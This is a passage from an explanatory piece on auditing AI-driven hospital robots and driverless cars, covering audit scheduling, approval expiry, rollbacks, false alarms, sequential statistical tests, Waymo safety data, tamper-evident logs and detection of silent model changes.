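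Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, four of which the auditor checks. The auditor never caught a company that knew the dates and inflated its figure only in the other eight rounds. When the auditor kept the randomly chosen dates secret, within the 12 rounds it caught every simulated company that inflated its figures, including those that tried to guess the dates. The simulation has no costs or penalties, so it shows what a known schedule makes possible but can't predict how many companies would exploit it.

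Unpredictable audits are slower to catch ordinary faults that nobody is hiding. Suppose the auditor rolls a 30-sided die every morning and visits the hospital whenever it shows a 1. The visits are still 30 days apart on average, and the date of the last one gives no clue to the next. But the average time between a fault appearing and the next visit is now about 30 days, compared with 15 if the visits were exactly 30 days apart, because some gaps are very long and a fault is more likely to appear in a long gap than a short one.

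Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) analysed this trade-off mathematically in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*. In their model, fixed dates work best when the inspector mainly wants information, and random dates work best when the main aim is to make a firm keep up its effort. When both matter, the inspector leaves each firm alone for a fixed period after an inspection, then inspects some firms as soon as that period ends and the rest at random times afterwards.

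By the same logic, the hospital could run detection tests on fixed dates, as long as nobody can swap the software beforehand. But it should keep the dates secret when it checks whether sensors are clean or whether nurses can find the stop button.

### Approvals that run out

An approval can also have an end date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from aviation, proposes that a governance document state which events end its validity, how long it lasts otherwise, and who must start the renewal. It found no current AI governance document that does this, so in effect these documents never expire. DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, instead requires the applicant to show that an approval still holds.

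*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that software read the list of events that end an approval, including new operating conditions, more consequential actions, the loss of a critical safeguard, and a model change that can alter tested behaviour. With a similar list, the hospital's system could flag the approval as soon as somebody added the children's ward to a robot's map. Some events happen outside the hospital, such as a provider's notice that it will retire a model version. *Auditing a Moving Target* recommends that a company renting the model treat this notice as a reason for a new audit, instead of leaving it to the IT department.

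*R-BED* records how strongly each finding depends on each component, and uses this to decide which findings still hold after a change. The table gives its default rules for handling findings.

| Size of the change | The finding depends critically on the changed part | It depends on the part to some extent | It hardly depends on the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person checks that it still holds | Keep it | Keep it |
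| Minor | Repeat the test | A person checks that it still holds | Keep it |
| Major | Discard it | Repeat the test | A person checks that it still holds |

Until someone repeats a test, the old result can support the existing approval up to a deadline, but it can't justify giving the robots more freedom. If the June update to the model that detects people counts as major, the hospital has to discard the results of January's corridor tests. The delivery times hardly depend on that model, so a person only has to check that the figures still hold.

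The result depends heavily on who decides that a change is major. If the manufacturer called the June update a patch, someone would only have to confirm that the corridor test results still held, and the robots could go on overlooking people in wheelchairs. Accountants have thresholds for what counts as a material error in a company's books, but *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that AI has no agreed equivalent. *R-BED* doesn't model the effect of many small patches, and leaves each organisation to set a limit on their total.

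Treating every change as major wouldn't work either. If each monthly update ended the approval and a new audit took three weeks, the fleet would have a valid approval for only nine days in every 30. It might be better to run the same short set of tests after every update and repeat more of the audit when the results change more. The amount of auditing would then no longer depend on who labels the update major or minor, although someone would still have to choose the tests and set the limits that trigger further auditing.

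### Stopping a robot, or giving it less to do

If a robot's approval expires while the robot is halfway down a corridor, the hospital still has to decide what to do with it. In ARC-2, Eide and Holt match the response to the kind of evidence.

| Trigger | Example from the fleet | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A robot breaks a hard safety limit | It hits someone or suddenly enters an unapproved area | Move to a safe state at once, with an emergency stop if necessary |
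| One critical ability fails badly | It stops recognising people | Narrow its duties immediately and evaluate it again |
| Several connected parts get worse quickly | Detection, steering and braking decline together | Narrow its duties and evaluate it again, then suspend or revoke its authorisation if the problem persists |
| A combined risk score rises | It makes slightly more hard stops and late deliveries | Check it more often, supervise it more closely or reduce its duties |

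The layers are separate because a single rule would miss some failures. If the hospital acted only when several parts deteriorated together, a robot whose steering and brakes still worked could keep driving after it had stopped detecting people. The combined score has the weaknesses of any composite, but it triggers only mild responses.

Eide and Holt also distinguish withdrawing a robot's authority from stopping its motors. If a robot is lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair, cutting the power could cause the injury the rule should prevent. Their procedure first puts the robot into a restricted mode and slows it down. The robot then continues to a safe intermediate point, for example by returning the patient to a supported position, and asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody comes in time, it makes a controlled stop. How long each step may take depends on the task, and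 Eide and Holt give no figures.

A delivery robot usually has a simpler task, but stopping it can still be dangerous. It might block a lift door or a team rushing to a cardiac arrest, so the hospital needs to choose places where a robot can wait safely.

*R-BED* also suggests default responses. Repeated near misses call for repairs, and a failed test of a safeguard leads to a stop if no other safeguard protects against the same harm. After a harm of a serious kind occurs, the system stops until someone has reviewed it. If the hospital counted every harmful contact as serious, the whole fleet would stop about once every 10 days. Withdrawing the robot involved, and stopping the fleet only after a severe injury or when other robots might share the fault, would be more practical.

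A robot also needs a way to regain its authority. In Eide and Holt's procedure, a person first confirms each consequential action before the robot carries it out, and the robot then undergoes a supervised trial. Next, an audit must establish the cause of the failure and confirm the repair. A robot that lost its authorisation altogether must also pass full certification again. Eide and Holt warn that permanent suspensions would give operators a reason to avoid detection instead of fixing the fault. Their earlier paper, *ARC* (2026), let an authorisation lapse when current performance no longer supported it, but a lapse alone gives the operator no way to restore the authorisation.

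### Why a half-installed update is worse on a robot

If an update caused a fault, the hospital can also return to the previous software, which engineers call a *rollback*. Companies often do this with websites. If an update fails after reaching half the servers, the company may leave the site running while engineers decide what to do, because a partly updated site is usually better than no site.

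*Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong default for robots. An arm with a half-installed grasping skill might make a dangerous movement while the engineers are still deciding. Also, if the installer crashes after switching to the new software but before completing its record, the log may list the update as failed while the robot is running it. An auditor would then attribute every later collision to the wrong version.

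One software update method saves the old version before the switch and sets a deadline for completing the update. If anything goes wrong, the system tries to restore the old version before recording the outcome. Researchers tested the method by introducing faults at 12 points in the process, 50 times each. The record matched the running software in all 600 trials, but in only 200 of another 600 with the rollback switched off.

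This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, as Qin and colleagues partly acknowledge, because most of the disagreements follow directly from leaving out the rollback. Agreement between the record and the software also doesn't make a robot safe. In 200 of the 600 trials counted as successful, the rollback failed, so the new version stayed active and the log correctly reported a failure. A delivery robot in that state should not drive until someone has examined it. The tests ran in a single software process and didn't cover a fleet of robots or the sudden loss of the whole process.

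Rolling back a bad update doesn't undo its physical effects. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of robots that open vials. If a bad update makes one spill a sample, restoring the old software won't recover the sample. The robot also needs a calibration check and a physical test before it returns to work. If worn tyres caused the fault, the robot will have the same problem with the old software.

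### Trying an update on a few robots first

A staged release limits the damage from a bad update by giving it to a few machines at first. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company does this for its online services. Each phase adds more machines, and software compares them with similar machines that still have the old version. If the updated machines do worse, the system rolls back the update or pauses it and alerts an engineer. Ordinary changes in traffic affect both groups, so the comparison allows for them.

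The hospital could put an update on 20 robots and leave the other 180 unchanged. If the update doubled the rate of harmful contacts and someone noticed after a week, it would have caused 0.07 extra contacts on average, compared with 0.7 if all 200 robots had received it. But the increase would be hard to notice, because 20 robots work only 1,400 hours in a week and would average 0.14 harmful contacts even at the doubled rate. The hospital would have to compare something more frequent, such as hard stops, which may not reveal the fault.

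The 20 robots also need to resemble the rest of the fleet. *Physical AI* warns that a better fleet average can hide a decline on one version of the hardware. If the hospital tried the update only on its newest robots, it might discover only later that the software overloads the older motors. A week in the quiet administrative wing would also be a poor test for the dementia ward.

A website can run the old and new versions of its software side by side and divide visitors between them. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) points out that a robot has only one set of motors, so it can't carry out both versions' commands at once. The new version can instead make its decisions in a simulator while the old one controls the robot. The simulation could show that the new software would have taken a different route, but it couldn't reliably show how a patient would have reacted.

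### How many alarms are real?

All of these responses depend on alarms, and most alarms may be false. Suppose 1 per cent of robot-weeks contain a fault, and the monitoring software raises an alarm in 90 per cent of those weeks and 5 per cent of the others. In 10,000 robot-weeks, which the fleet completes in about a year, the 100 with a fault produce 90 alarms and the 9,900 without one produce 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are real.

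That is about 12 alarms a week, 10 of them false. The hospital's technicians would probably soon stop hurrying to investigate them. KL and colleagues found that engineers at Meta learned to ignore checks that often failed without cause. The company began to measure how often each check was wrong and let engineers test new thresholds on 30 days of past data. Within a year, the false-positive rate across its services fell from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent.

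For the hospital, reducing false alarms would help much more than catching the last few faults. If the software detected every fault but raised an alarm in 5 per cent of sound weeks, only 17 per cent of alarms would be real. If it still caught 90 per cent of faults but cut false alarms to 1 per cent of sound weeks, 48 per cent would be real. The hospital would have to check that a stricter alarm threshold didn't make the software miss more faults.

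Because the alarm has a 15 per cent chance of being real, the hospital should choose a response that wastes little time or money if the robot turns out to be sound. A technician could inspect the robot the same day, and until then it could drive more slowly and stay off the dementia ward. One such alarm wouldn't justify rolling back the whole fleet or revoking its approval. Eide and Holt likewise recommend inexpensive responses to triggers that are often wrong.

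The kind of fault also matters. Because there are 5.5 false alarms for every real one, withdrawing the robot makes sense if leaving a faulty robot at work would do more than 5.5 times as much damage as needlessly withdrawing a sound one. That is probably true for failing brakes, but not for slow deliveries.

A second check can justify a stronger response. If both checks have the same error rates and make independent mistakes, the chance of a real fault rises to about 77 per cent when both raise an alarm. Two programs that use the same dirty camera aren't independent, so a technician should test the robot with a separate instrument. An unusually high number of alarms can also justify acting before inspections are finished. If 40 robots raise the same alarm in the week after an update, instead of the usual 12, the hospital should pause the update.

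## How much operating data does a sound verdict need?

The hospital's fleet works 60,000 hours a month. Whether that is enough data depends on how rare the harm is and how small a change the auditor wants to detect. A day may be enough to judge frequent events such as late deliveries, while severe injuries may require more than several years.

### A month without a severe injury

Suppose the robots work for *n* hours and nobody suffers a severe injury. If such injuries happen independently at a constant rate *r*, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rn*). The auditor can ask how high the rate could be before a clean record became implausible, say less than 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = 3.0, so with 95 per cent confidence

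*r* < 3/*n*

For one month, the limit is 3/60,000, or one severe injury per 20,000 hours. That is as high as the fleet's rate for harmful contacts of every kind, including bruised toes, so a month without a severe injury offers little reassurance. To show that severe injuries happen less than once per million hours, the fleet would have to work three million hours without one, which would take 50 months. If one severe injury happened during that time, the limit would rise to about 4.7/*n* and the fleet would need 79 months.

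Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles. By the same arithmetic, the hospital would need 96 harmful contacts, or 32 months, to estimate its rate that precisely.

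### Has the fleet become more dangerous?

An auditor usually wants to know whether the rate of harmful contacts has risen since the last audit. The fleet is expected to have three a month, but the count varies so much by chance that an alarm set at four or five would often go off even if the rate had not changed. The table shows what happens with higher thresholds.

| Period | Expected contacts | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
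|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 | 7 | 3.4% | 39% |
| 3 months | 9 | 15 | 4.2% | 79% |
| 6 months | 18 | 26 | 4.5% | 97% |

A month of data will probably be too little to detect a doubling in the rate of harmful contacts. If the rate rose by half, the monthly alarm would detect it about 17 per cent of the time. Three months of data make detection much more reliable, but by then a doubled rate has caused nine extra harmful contacts on average, and the manufacturer has changed the software three times.

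The auditor can pool the months or judge each version separately. Pooling assumes that the versions are about equally safe. Suppose five versions run for a month each at the normal contact rate and a sixth runs for a month at double that rate. The expected six-month total rises from 18 contacts to just 21, so an alarm set at 26 goes off only about 16 per cent of the time. If the auditor judges each version separately, a month provides too little data for a confident verdict.

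A compromise is to give older data less weight. For example, if the previous five months had 15 contacts in 300,000 hours, at one fifth weight they count as three contacts in 60,000 hours. If the new version has six contacts in its first 60,000 hours, the combined estimate is nine in 120,000, or 1.5 times the old rate. But the result depends heavily on the chosen weight, which is a judgement about how much the update changed.

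Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, mostly pools data from all its software releases when it compares its crashes with those of human drivers. It argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, that recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking routinely group several manufacturers together. These are good reasons to pool when judging whether the service has been safer than human drivers so far. Pooled data is little help in judging a new release, which Waymo assesses separately through tests and a safety case.

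### Checking every week

The hospital cannot make up for scarce data by testing it more often, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the auditor runs a separate test every week, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent, even if nothing is wrong with the robots.

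A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent among the 52 tests, so that each has a false-alarm chance of at most about 0.1 per cent. With 0.7 harmful contacts expected a week across the fleet, the alarm threshold would have to be five. Even if that rate doubled, a week with five or more contacts would occur only about once every 70 weeks, so the correction would also prevent nearly all true alarms.

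A *sequential test* stays valid however often the auditor checks the data. In one family of such tests, described in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023), an imaginary sceptic bets against the system under audit. The odds are fair if the system is sound, so the sceptic shouldn't expect to make much money, and if they do, the system probably isn't sound.

For the hospital, the sceptic could start with a wealth of 1 and bet each week that the rate of harmful contacts has doubled. If *k* people suffer harmful contacts in a week when the old rate predicts *μ*, then

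*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × 2ᵏ × e^(−*μ*)

where *W*ₜ is the wealth after week *t*. At the old rate, the average value of 2ᵏ is e^*μ*, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the bet is fair. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/*α* to at most *α*. With *α* = 0.05, the auditor raises the alarm at a wealth of 20. The auditor can look every week for years, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5 per cent.

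With *μ* = 0.7, a week without contacts halves the wealth, one contact leaves it almost unchanged, two double it and three multiply it by nearly four. Eight bad weeks might go like this:

| Week | Harmful contacts | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.89 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.87 |
| 6 | 2 | 7.68 |
| 7 | 1 | 7.63 |
| 8 | 3 | 30.3 |

The alarm goes off in week 8, after 13 contacts instead of the expected 5.6. This is a little early, since at a doubled rate the alarm takes about three months on average, which is no faster than waiting three months and counting. The test makes it safe to check early and responds sooner when the rate has risen a lot, but it is still limited by how much data the fleet has produced.

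The test is also slower to detect a problem after a long good spell. At the normal rate the sceptic slowly loses money, and after six quiet months the wealth is typically about 0.004. If the rate then doubles, winning back the losses takes about 20 extra weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a standard remedy, which is to start a new test at every time step and raise the alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee. With weekly starts and *α* = 0.05, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 weeks, and the hospital would need a threshold of about 104 to guarantee an average of at least two years. Restarting only after each monthly update also weakens the guarantee, because the chance of at least one false alarm across 12 separate tests a year could be as high as 46 per cent.

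### From fairness audits to robot trials

Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted to avoid alarms about harmless changes. Many earlier methods raised an alarm whenever a model's inputs changed, even though a robot may work just as well in corridors with new wallpaper. Their test instead compares the model's error rate in use with its error rate before release. It calculates an upper limit for the old rate and a continually updated lower limit for the new one, and raises an alarm only when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a preset tolerance.

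In one experiment, researchers trained a model to read handwritten digits and then fed it distorted images in batches of 50. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. These results are a good reason for auditors to measure errors instead of guessing which changes matter.

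The method suits errors that happen fairly often. In a simulation, estimating the pre-release error rate from 1,000 labelled examples left a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. That might be adequate for measuring how often a robot fails to recognise someone in a corridor test, but it is useless for an injury that happens once in 20,000 hours.

Chugg and colleagues compare how a system treats two groups. At each step the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by 1 + *λ*(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁), where *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are the system's outputs for a member of each group and *λ* is the bet size, which the sceptic chooses from past data. An auditor of the fleet could use this to check whether robots give way to wheelchair users as often as to people walking. The data needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so a gap half as large takes about four times as much data, and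 somewhat more because of a logarithmic term.

The researchers tried the method on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test on each new batch without a correction produced far too many false alarms. A correction that halved the permitted error rate with each batch mostly reduced them but made detection slower than with the betting test. The betting test also kept its guarantee when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through. But it is not guaranteed to detect a gap that opens and then closes, so it could miss a fault that lasts for only one software version.

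The same test can handle uneven samples if the auditor knows how likely each item was to enter the sample. This would help a hospital that deliberately watches more video from the dementia ward, although the correction slows the test down.

Later work extends the approach. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay is shorter for more harmful shifts. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses betting to check whether a language model's behaviour has changed.

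Roboticists have a similar problem when they compare two *policies*, the programs that choose a robot's actions. They often have only 10 to 60 trials of each, and may be tempted to run a few more if the result is unclear. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) showed that applying an ordinary test after every trial pushes its error rate above the intended limit. Their method, STEP, works out in advance which running scores justify stopping, given a maximum number of trials. It needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods.

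STEP needed about 20 trials of each policy to distinguish a towel-folding policy that succeeded 56 per cent of the time from one that succeeded 92 per cent of the time, although the researchers had run 50 of each. Smaller differences were much harder to detect. In another task, a robot had to put a carrot on a plate in two settings that differed in how often distracting objects lay nearby. It succeeded in 59 of 100 trials in one and 68 of 100 in the other, and neither STEP nor the rival methods could confirm a difference. In simulation, it took 225 trials of each policy to distinguish one that never stacked a cube from one that did so 3 per cent of the time. A morning of corridor tests would therefore be unlikely to show the hospital that an update had made a rare failure slightly more common.

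Finer scores reduce the number of runs needed for a verdict. Pass-or-fail scoring gives the same mark to a robot that nearly finished and one that never moved. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, a betting test that accepts any bounded score, such as the share of a task completed. On five simulated tasks, N-SCORE with partial credit needed 598 runs, compared with 1,280 for STEP with pass-or-fail scoring and 2,000 for a fixed-size test. On real robots, the figures were 286, 376 and 500. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to ranking several policies, which would suit a manufacturer choosing among candidate updates.

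### The robot fleet with the most data

Waymo has far more data than any hospital. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
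|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and its crash counts can be calculated from those. The intervals in the table come from applying the exact Poisson method to Waymo's counts and treating the human figures as exact. They account for chance but not for mistakes in the comparison.

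Waymo's cars drove another 50.7 million miles in the three months after March 2026, found by subtracting its previous figures from its latest ones, and the total number of serious-injury crashes stayed at three. Human drivers would have had about eight more over that distance, and at that rate the chance of having none is about one in 3,000. A quarter is therefore long enough for Waymo to reach a verdict on serious injuries. The count could still rise, however, because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

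Waymo has still driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it doesn't report them separately. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three fatalities over 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had none over that distance, we could not quite be 95 per cent confident that its fatality rate was lower.

Waymo runs the comparison itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.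 The result rests on 64 crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent.

Results vary widely by city. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. In its latest figures, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The adjustment is reasonable because dense areas tend to have more crashes, but it makes the result depend on a model as well as on crash counts.

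Several other objections concern the human side of the comparison:

- **People don't report every crash.** Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.
- **The average driver is a low bar.** The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which Waymo worked on with the insurer Swiss Re. Compared with recent human-driven cars, Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims, almost as large a difference as with all cars.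 Nobody has a good mileage figure for sober, attentive drivers.
- **An empty taxi has nobody inside to hurt.** This probably explains part of the reduction in injuries. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by about as much.
- **Driving conditions may not match.** Waymo leaves out motorways and uses local crash data, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so it can't adjust for the time of day.

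None of these objections seems large enough to explain a reduction of 80 per cent or more. But the comparison doesn't show whether the cars are safe enough, as Waymo acknowledges, or whether a particular release is safe enough.

IIHS is more critical of the system that produces the data, which it considers inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and then judge, crash by crash, whether a person would have reported it, which was true of only 22 per cent of 736 crashes. The reporting threshold for minor damage also rose in 2025, so the total crash count could fall even if the driving did not improve. Any long series of audit results needs release notes like those Waymo (2025) publishes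 to explain changes in its data and methods.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates because mileage data are missing. The comparison covers every company that files federal reports, and its results point in the same direction as Waymo's, but it can't show how often any company's cars crash. The paper also notes that Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was already 80 per cent after 7.1 million miles. The hundreds of millions of miles since then have mainly made that estimate more certain.

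### Counting near misses instead

Few operators have logged hundreds of millions of miles, so auditors often use *proxy measures*, frequent events that stand in for rare harm. Suppose the robots make a hard stop once every 20 hours, which is 100 a day across the fleet, give or take about 10 by chance. A doubling in hard stops would be obvious by the next morning, whereas a doubling in harmful contacts would take months to detect.

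The difficulty is knowing whether hard stops predict injuries. Waymo's data allow a rough check of a similar proxy, the use of all injury crashes to predict serious ones. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes predicts about 10 serious crashes, but Waymo had three. The proxy correctly predicted a reduction in serious crashes but underestimated its size, probably because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 per cent, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent.

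In this case the proxy overstated the danger, but it could just as easily understate it. A robot that fails to detect a wheelchair makes no hard stop, so the count of hard stops could fall as the danger rises. A better proxy would be how close the robots come to people, measured by a sensor that doesn't depend on the robots' own detection.

A proxy also needs a baseline for comparison. Waymo estimates that 41 per cent of the collisions it reports changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than one mile an hour, but it says there is currently no reliable comparable figure for human drivers.

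A proxy has to be checked against the rare events it was supposed to replace. Suppose half the fleet's hours are on wards with twice as many hard stops, and harmful contacts are also twice as common there. In a year, those wards would have about 24 contacts and the others 12. If the wards were equally dangerous, a split at least that uneven would still happen by chance 6 or 7 per cent of the time. A year of data would therefore barely confirm even a perfect proxy, and the manufacturer would have issued 12 updates by then. The hospital should use hard stops to decide where to look first, and keep counting injuries.

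### Missing reports and dangerous corners

All these calculations assume that someone records every harmful contact. If the hospital learns of only half of them, the expected number of recorded contacts is 1.5 a month. The threshold then has to be five to keep false alarms below 5 per cent, and the chance of catching a doubled rate in a month falls from 39 to 18 per cent. The upper limit that a month with no recorded contacts places on the true rate also doubles. A change in reporting is even harder to handle. If a training session persuades nurses to report every bump, the recorded rate could double while the robots behave exactly as before.

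Podkopaev and Ramdas's test works even when the correct answers arrive late, but it still requires them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on a statistical method that combines many labels from a model with a few from people. The hospital could have a model mark thousands of video segments, ask people to mark a few hundred of the same ones, and use the differences to correct the total. The correction works only if the segments people mark include enough of the model's mistakes, which is unlikely when the event being counted is a harmful contact.

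Harmful contacts may also come in clusters. A blind corner beside the linen store might cause several in a month before anyone puts up a mirror. Suppose contacts always came in pairs, with the same average of three a month. The chance of seven or more in a normal month would rise from 3.4 to 6.6 per cent, because four pairs would be enough. A clean month would also be weaker evidence, because its probability at the normal rate would be 22 per cent instead of 5. The upper limit would be 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

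N-SCORE has the same weakness because it assumes independent trials under the same conditions. Vadlamani and colleagues point to newer methods for fairness audits that drop this assumption, and suggest a similar approach for safety once someone has defined what counts as safe. Meanwhile, an auditor can count causes as well as contacts, treating five bumps at one corner as one problem.

Combining data from many hospitals would help detect changes that affect all of them, but not a change at just one. A manufacturer with 50 similar fleets would expect about 150 harmful contacts a month, and if an update doubled the rate everywhere, it would probably notice within three days. If the rate doubled at only one hospital, perhaps because of its narrow corridors, the total would rise from 150 to 153, which is too small a rise to notice. Testing each hospital separately would mean relying on small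 numbers again, and 50 monthly tests with a 3.4 per cent false-alarm rate would produce one or two false alarms every month. The manufacturer could use the combined data to judge its updates, and send someone to look at the corridors of any hospital that stands out.

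## Can the auditor trust what it is shown?

The manufacturer of the hospital's robots supplies most of the evidence about them, and it could lose the contract if the verdict is bad. It might leave out an unfavorable log or send its best robot for testing. Evidence can also mislead unintentionally, for example if a supplier updates a model without announcing it. An auditor can check for all of these, but every check can miss something.

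### Altered and missing logs

To make tampering noticeable, engineers use a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint. In a *hash chain*, the program calculates each log entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

*L*ᵢ = *H*(*L*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*)

If someone edits robot 114's log so that its speed at 14:32 reads 0.8 metres a second instead of 1.1, the fingerprints for that entry and every later entry no longer match. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, keeps this kind of chained log of every decision to accept an action, reject it or ask for approval.

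Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate every fingerprint and produce a new chain with no visible breaks. *Traceable World State* (2026) describes a similar log for robots and therefore calls it tamper-evident, not tamper-proof. The remedy is to keep a recent fingerprint where the manufacturer can't change it. If the robots sent one to the auditor every hour, only the latest hour of the log could be changed unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* suggests storing a fingerprint elsewhere after every privileged action when the risk is high.

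Intruders can also tamper with logs. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes a sealing method for robot logs that detects deleted or shortened records, but it protects only entries made before an intruder takes control of the machine. A sealed entry can also be wrong from the start, for example because a speed sensor was badly calibrated. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that the security features of ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, protect messages between programs but don't establish that the data match the robot's physical state.

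A manufacturer can also hand over genuine logs but choose only the favorable ones. An auditor who asks for "a typical week" may get logs from a quiet week in the administrative wing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors sample logs at random, and that employees have protected ways to report concealment, possibly with a reward. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

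The hospital's auditor can also compare the logs with records that the manufacturer doesn't control, such as those from the lifts. If a tenth of the robots' logs were missing, looking up 22 randomly chosen lift trips in them would give about a 90 per cent chance of finding a gap. But if the manufacturer had removed only the few minutes around each of the month's three harmful contacts, checking random lift trips would almost never reveal the gaps. The auditor would have to start from the accident book and look for each accident in the logs.

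### Testing the right robot

A manufacturer may fit a robot with new tyres and clean its cameras before a test. The results can then be accurate for that robot but poor evidence of how the other 199 in a fleet of 200 perform. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the same risk at AI companies, which run many versions of their models at once and may submit only the best-behaved one for audit.

The auditor should therefore choose robots from the wards without notice and test them before anyone services them. This works well if the whole fleet differs from the manufacturer's test robot, but less well if only a few robots are faulty. If 10 of the 200 have worn brakes, a random sample of 10 has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one. The auditor would have to test about 51 robots to raise the chance to 95 per cent.

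Software versions are easier to check, because a program can compare all 200 robots with the certified baseline overnight. That comparison depends on each robot reporting its own software correctly. Some computers have a security chip that measures the software at start-up and signs the result, which makes a report much harder to fake. But the chip can't check a model that runs on a supplier's servers.

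### Has the supplier changed the model?

Suppose the robots send difficult situations to a rented model, which chooses what they should do. The auditor can send the model the same situation in January and June, but one different answer does little to prove that the model has changed, because such models often vary their answers. The auditor therefore needs many answers from each month, and in this example has 100 from each about the same blocked corridor.

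| Choice | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 70 | 50 |
| Steer round | 20 | 40 |
| Ask for help | 10 | 10 |

To test whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor splits all 200 answers at random into two groups of 100 and measures how much the groups differ. After thousands of repeats, fewer than 1 per cent of the random splits would differ as much as January and June do, which is good evidence of a change. *AgentProv* (2026) applies this kind of test to an AI agent's choice of software tools, which is close to what an auditor of robots would need.

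Counting doesn't work for long written answers, because the model hardly ever repeats one exactly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead measured how similar the answers were. They counted the positions at which two answers to the same request had the same *token*, meaning a word or part of a word. The distance between two sets of answers is then

average matches within set A + average matches within set B − 2 × average matches between A and B

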